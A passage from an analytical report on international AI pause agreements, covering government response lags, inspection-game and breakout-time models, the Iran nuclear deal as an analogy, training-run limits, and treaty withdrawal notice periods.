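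If a government had only ten days, all four lags would have to shrink, and their total would have to fall by about 98%. A government could prepare to act quickly by gaining access to the rival's systems years earlier, and to decide quickly by giving a small group the authority to attack. Meir's government decided within hours in 1973. Assessment is the least realistic entry in the column, because the government would have only three days to become sure enough to attack a nuclear power. Even the quickest assessment of the foreign threats considered earlier took weeks. A state that feared a takeoff this fast would have to respond to the rival's preparations for it, or rely on chips that block the work automatically.

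A takeoff of days would need either many rounds of improvement, each lasting hours, or one enormous jump. Ord's work on generation times gives good reason to think this is less likely than a takeoff of months. But nobody has shown how short a round could get, and the AI Futures Project's simulations include takeoffs of months, which would already be too fast for most governments to respond.

Analysts might not be able to tell which speed they were facing even with perfect data. Ord shows that a limited stretch of growth cannot reveal whether a process will explode, because a curve that later shoots upwards can look the same for months as one that levels off. Alarming monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, for example, fits a pattern that never reaches infinity. Popular measures can also mislead. An infinite time horizon would show only that an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds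 of task in the test. A government that waited for the curve to become clear could lose several months, but in a six-month takeoff it has only six weeks to spare.

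## Formal models of monitoring and breakout time

Governments could agree to stop AI research well short of the dangerous level, so that they wouldn't have to judge a takeoff from its early months. They would then need to know how quickly a government that secretly resumed research could reach that level, and how often inspectors would have to check. Mathematicians have worked on similar problems since the early 1960s, when they studied how to verify a ban on nuclear tests.

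### Inspecting against a deadline

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to deter an operator who can break the rules at any moment. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) added a deadline called the critical time. If inspectors take longer than this to detect a violation, the agreement has failed. In the terms used here, the critical time is the longest detection lag that still lets the response arrive in time.

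The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives times ranging from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

Divide a year into *n* periods, each as long as the critical time, and let inspectors make *k* visits at random. Let *s* be the chance that a visit exposes a recent violation, *g* the operator's gain from cheating successfully and *b* its loss if caught. If there are no false alarms, cheating does not pay when

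*k* ÷ *n* > 1 ÷ [*s*(1 + *b* ÷ *g*)].

Avenhaus and Krieger apply this to a museum's night watchman. A theft takes 15 minutes, so a 12-hour shift has 48 periods of that length. If a thief's penalty for being caught is three times the gain from stealing, the watchman should make about 12 rounds per shift, or one an hour.

Suppose inspectors must find a secret AI project within a month, they never miss one on a visit, and the penalty for cheating equals the gain. Deterring a cheat then takes just over six visits a year, or just over 26 if the deadline is a week. If each visit has only a 50% chance of exposing the project, even a visit in every period is not quite enough. Nor is it enough if inspectors never miss a project but a cheat loses nothing by being caught, which was Iklé's worry about arms control.

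False alarms make short deadlines harder to enforce, because they punish honest operators. In an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, a quarter of visits to an honest operator raise a false alarm, and the operator loses about a twentieth of what successful cheating would bring each time. With 50 periods, deterring cheating takes 33 visits under their formula, up from 27 without false alarms. With 120 periods, no number of visits deters cheating. After 67 visits, an honest operator expects to lose more from false alarms than a cheat expects to lose when inspectors arrive in time. If the periods fill a year, 50 periods correspond to a deadline of about a week, and 120 to about three days.

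### A leader, a follower and a takeoff

These games take the deadline as given. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives it from a model of AI progress. A capability index *F* runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

growth rate of *F* = *φ*(*F*) × (computing power used for research)^0.5.

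Here *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is at capability *F*, and it rises tenfold as *F* goes from 0 to 1. Because of the exponent, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. Computing power doubles every six months.

Gan sets the length of a full-speed takeoff at 18 months, following the AI Futures Project. By the same equation, the four successive quarters of the growth in capability take about 11, 4, 2 and 1 months, so the second half takes only about 3 months. In the earlier example, assessment, decision and action took six months, so a government that noticed this takeoff halfway through the growth in capability would finish responding about three months after the takeoff ended.

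A second equation describes a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader:

growth rate of the follower's capability = own research + *δ* × gap.

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. It closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month, 10.6% in Gan's example. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must do more of the work itself. With a constant speed of own research *a* and a starting gap *G*,

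catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG* ÷ *a*) ÷ *δ*.

The follower in the example starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only around six months. Gan's argument is a reason to think it might take longer. But Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and then calculated that diffusion must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress, so the model explains how catching up could take a year but does not show that it would.

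### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

Suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly starts again. The leader's response in Gan's model is to resume its own research, which is a milder step than sabotage. It has to do so before the follower catches up:

response window = catch-up time − implementation delay.

The implementation delay, or action lag, is the time the leader needs to restart. Detection, assessment and the decision must all happen within the window. Gan's main example sets the delay to zero and assumes that every finding of cheating is true and public, so leaders have no reason to dispute the findings.

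Let monitoring produce findings at an average rate of *m* a month while a country is cheating. The chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

The chance of catching the cheat in time depends only on *m* × *w*, the monitoring rate times the response window. The monitoring rate needed for deterrence is therefore inversely proportional to the window, so if the window halves, the rate must double.

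How high that chance has to be depends on what each country stands to gain or lose. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, which combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
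| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

A cheat gains 0.7 if its rival responds too late and loses 1.5 if its rival responds in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of a timely finding reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32%. To give that chance, *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.032 findings a month, a rate at which monitors would take 31 months on average to find a cheat.

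That is enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government would need six times as much monitoring to reduce that to 10%.

Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*. A country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least

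0.383 ÷ 0.056 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. If the actual window is shorter, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If it is longer, both can do better by accepting and keeping the agreement. Even then, they may still race, because each country will race if it expects the other to.

### Why time runs out during a pause

The capability gap stays the same while both countries obey, but factories keep making chips. A follower that cheats in the second year has more computing power than one that cheats on the first day, so it needs less time to catch up.

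| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement no longer benefits both sides. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, neither country would have reason to join.

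Even a short implementation delay makes the agreement fail much sooner. A one-month delay brings the last date on which it works forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay to month 10.9. If the leader needed the full six months from the earlier example to assess a finding, decide and act, the catch-up time would have to be at least 12.9 months, so the agreement would not work even on its first day. If the leader needed two and a half months, as a well-prepared government might, the agreement would last until about month 9. Agreeing in advance on what counts as proof could therefore be as valuable as buying better sensors.

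A fixed deadline for detection would also become too late as the pause continues. Detection within ten months is soon enough at the start, but a follower that cheats at month 12 catches up in 8.61 months. Gan suggests tightening the deadline over time or scheduling an earlier end to the pause. For comparison, the pause in Plan A, the deal described in *AI 2040*, is meant to last five years.

Slowing the follower also lengthens the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, for instance by guarding research secrets better, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to only 13.3 months at first, but also slows the later decline. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in the model would stay at its starting value. A treaty that limited chips as well as research could therefore last much longer, if nobody found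 ways to do the same research with fewer chips.

### Rivals of similar strength

A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could never reach an agreement at the original price of monitoring, but they could start one at half that price, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

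The United States and China probably fall somewhere between these cases. The follower in the main example does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. China appears to have far more computing power than that, about a sixth of the world's total by the rough estimates mentioned earlier. Gan also considers a follower whose own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, which takes about 18% of the leader's computing power. That follower catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. The estimates of China's computing power could be badly wrong, but they suggest that a pause between these two countries would be shorter than in the main example.

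If the rivals are equally capable, one that cheats is ahead from its first day of cheating. The agreement can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. It would last until month 12.4 if the cheat needed a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it could never start if a six-month lead were enough.

### Testing the payoffs and the leader's window

Gan did not estimate the payoffs from evidence, and changing them changes the results considerably. The table shows how long the agreement lasts under different assumptions. The figures for the value of control come from putting other numbers into Gan's equations.

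| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Controlling advanced AI is worth 3 instead of 4 | About 30 |
| Controlling advanced AI is worth 6 instead of 4 | About 12 |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader expects 60% of control after a race | 2.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
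| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The length of takeoff matters little here because Gan holds the initial catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. If a slower takeoff also made the follower slower to catch up, the agreement would last longer.

The leader might cheat as well. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond, although the leader's computing power is growing too. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4. If the leader's advantage becomes decisive only after the whole takeoff, the agreement still ends at month 18.9.

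The threat to resume racing must also be credible. In the main example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a country that catches its rival still prefers racing (a payoff of 1.0) to waiting (0.6). In Gan's simulations of the takeoff itself, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk, so the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join in, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be credible, but by month 10.4 the window is too short. When a race carries only a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately. For the agreement to hold, governments therefore have to believe that a race is dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that they would never resume it.

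Gan's model overstates the threat from the follower because it counts a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the leader restarts with far more computing power and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. The short window matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm, perhaps with cyberweapons.

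Better monitoring could even increase the danger near the end of a race. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification reduces tension early in the race, but a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. The paper recommends combining verification with a promise to share the benefits. Sharing would also help in Gan's game, where the agreement lasts much longer if sole control of advanced AI is worth less.

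### The Iran deal's one-year target

Another approach is to decide how much time a response needs and then set the limits to provide it. Negotiators did this in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. They could check the target with simple division:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year).

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 of them. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 old centrifuges, each capable of about 0.9 units a year, which gives a breakout time of 1.1 years. Iran could also keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, which would have saved some of the work and shortened the breakout time to about a year.

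Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, so estimates of its breakout time quickly reflected a change in either. After the deal broke down, better centrifuges and a stock of more highly enriched uranium cut the breakout time to one or two weeks by July 2024, according to the American secretary of state. That was only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, and building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

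### Choosing a breakout time for AI

A proposal published in September 2026 would apply the same method to an AI pause. It aims for a breakout time of two to three years, measured from the best permitted AI to a dangerous capability, such as fully autonomous AI research or the ability to carry out a biological attack. The target is long to allow for error. If negotiators aim for three years and are badly wrong, governments might still have one year to react, whereas a one-year target might leave them only four months.

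The proposal estimates that fully autonomous research was only one to two years away, so a pause at the existing frontier would have missed the target. It favours destroying the most capable models, including GPT-6. But it also estimates that the best openly available models are only six to eight months behind the leading ones, and nobody can recall the open models. Destroying every closed model would therefore gain at most about eight months at the current pace. The rest of the time would have to come from limits on chips. The stronger the model negotiators permitted, the fewer chips each developer could have.

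In Gan's growth equation, the time a cheat needs to finish takeoff depends heavily on how far takeoff has progressed when the pause begins. Suppose a cheat has all of the leader's computing power, and that power stops growing on the day of the pause. If the pause starts at the beginning of takeoff, the cheat needs about 32 months to reach the end, which meets the two-year target. If the pause starts halfway through, the cheat needs only about 3 months. To stretch that to two years, the agreement would have to cut the cheat's computing power by a factor of about 57.

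Even that estimate depends heavily on Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same drastic cut would give a breakout time of under 11 months. By contrast, an inspector who misjudges the output of centrifuges by 20% misjudges the breakout time by roughly the same percentage.

Progress in AI is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, partly because each improvement in AI can speed up the next. A stock of partly enriched uranium also shortens the work that remains, since the first stages of enrichment take most of the effort. But enriched uranium doesn't make the centrifuges faster, and physicists can calculate exactly how much work the stock saves. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much GPT-6 would speed up the development of its successors.

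The end point is also uncertain. Weapons designers know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous AI. Their draft treaty therefore bans any run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek-R1 took, and requires approval for runs above 10²². They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would make any fixed limit less effective. If secret research doubled efficiency every year, after two years a run at the limit could achieve as much as a run of R1's size does today.

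A limit on training would not by itself guarantee a breakout time, since a government could exceed the limit as soon as it decided to cheat. Having few chips and starting from a weak model would slow it down. Inspectors can count declared chips, but they would find it much harder to confirm which model the government would start from. When Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, other countries could weigh it, but a government that agreed to delete a model could keep a copy on a few storage drives. Its breakout time would then be as short as before, while its rivals would believe they had gained months.

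Negotiators would have to revise the limits whenever new methods became known. The September 2026 proposal would lower the permitted level of capability after a leaked improvement, perhaps by requiring developers to destroy another model. Members would have strong reasons to dispute whether an improvement was large enough to require this, and the breakout time would stay too short while they argued.

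### Notice before leaving

A state might also leave an agreement openly. Many treaties require notice before withdrawal, which warns the remaining members without their having to detect anything and leaves them very little to assess. In the earlier example, deciding and acting took four months, so with four months' notice the others could be ready by the day the state was free to begin its project.

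Finke also recommends a four-month notice period, in this case for leaving an agreement that limits the size of training runs, but for a different reason. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to compete and started building a data center, members could leave before it was finished, since the fastest build so far took four months. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more warning, but it might leave a departing member unable to answer an outside threat.

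Four months' notice is fairly short compared with other treaties. Among 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites, about 28% had shorter notice periods. The START nuclear treaty required six months and its successor, New START, three. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years, which was reasonable because battleships took years to build. Finke acknowledges that data centers may be built faster in future, particularly if the limit is low enough for a small one to exceed it. If construction took two months, a member that gave four months' notice when it began would not be free to act until two months after the data center was finished.

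A notice period also gives the departing state time to prepare. It could order chips, hire researchers and write code while still obeying the limit on training, then begin its run on the first permitted day.

Governments do not always respect the notice period they agreed to. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it would be out of the treaty the next day because it had already served all but one day of its notice.
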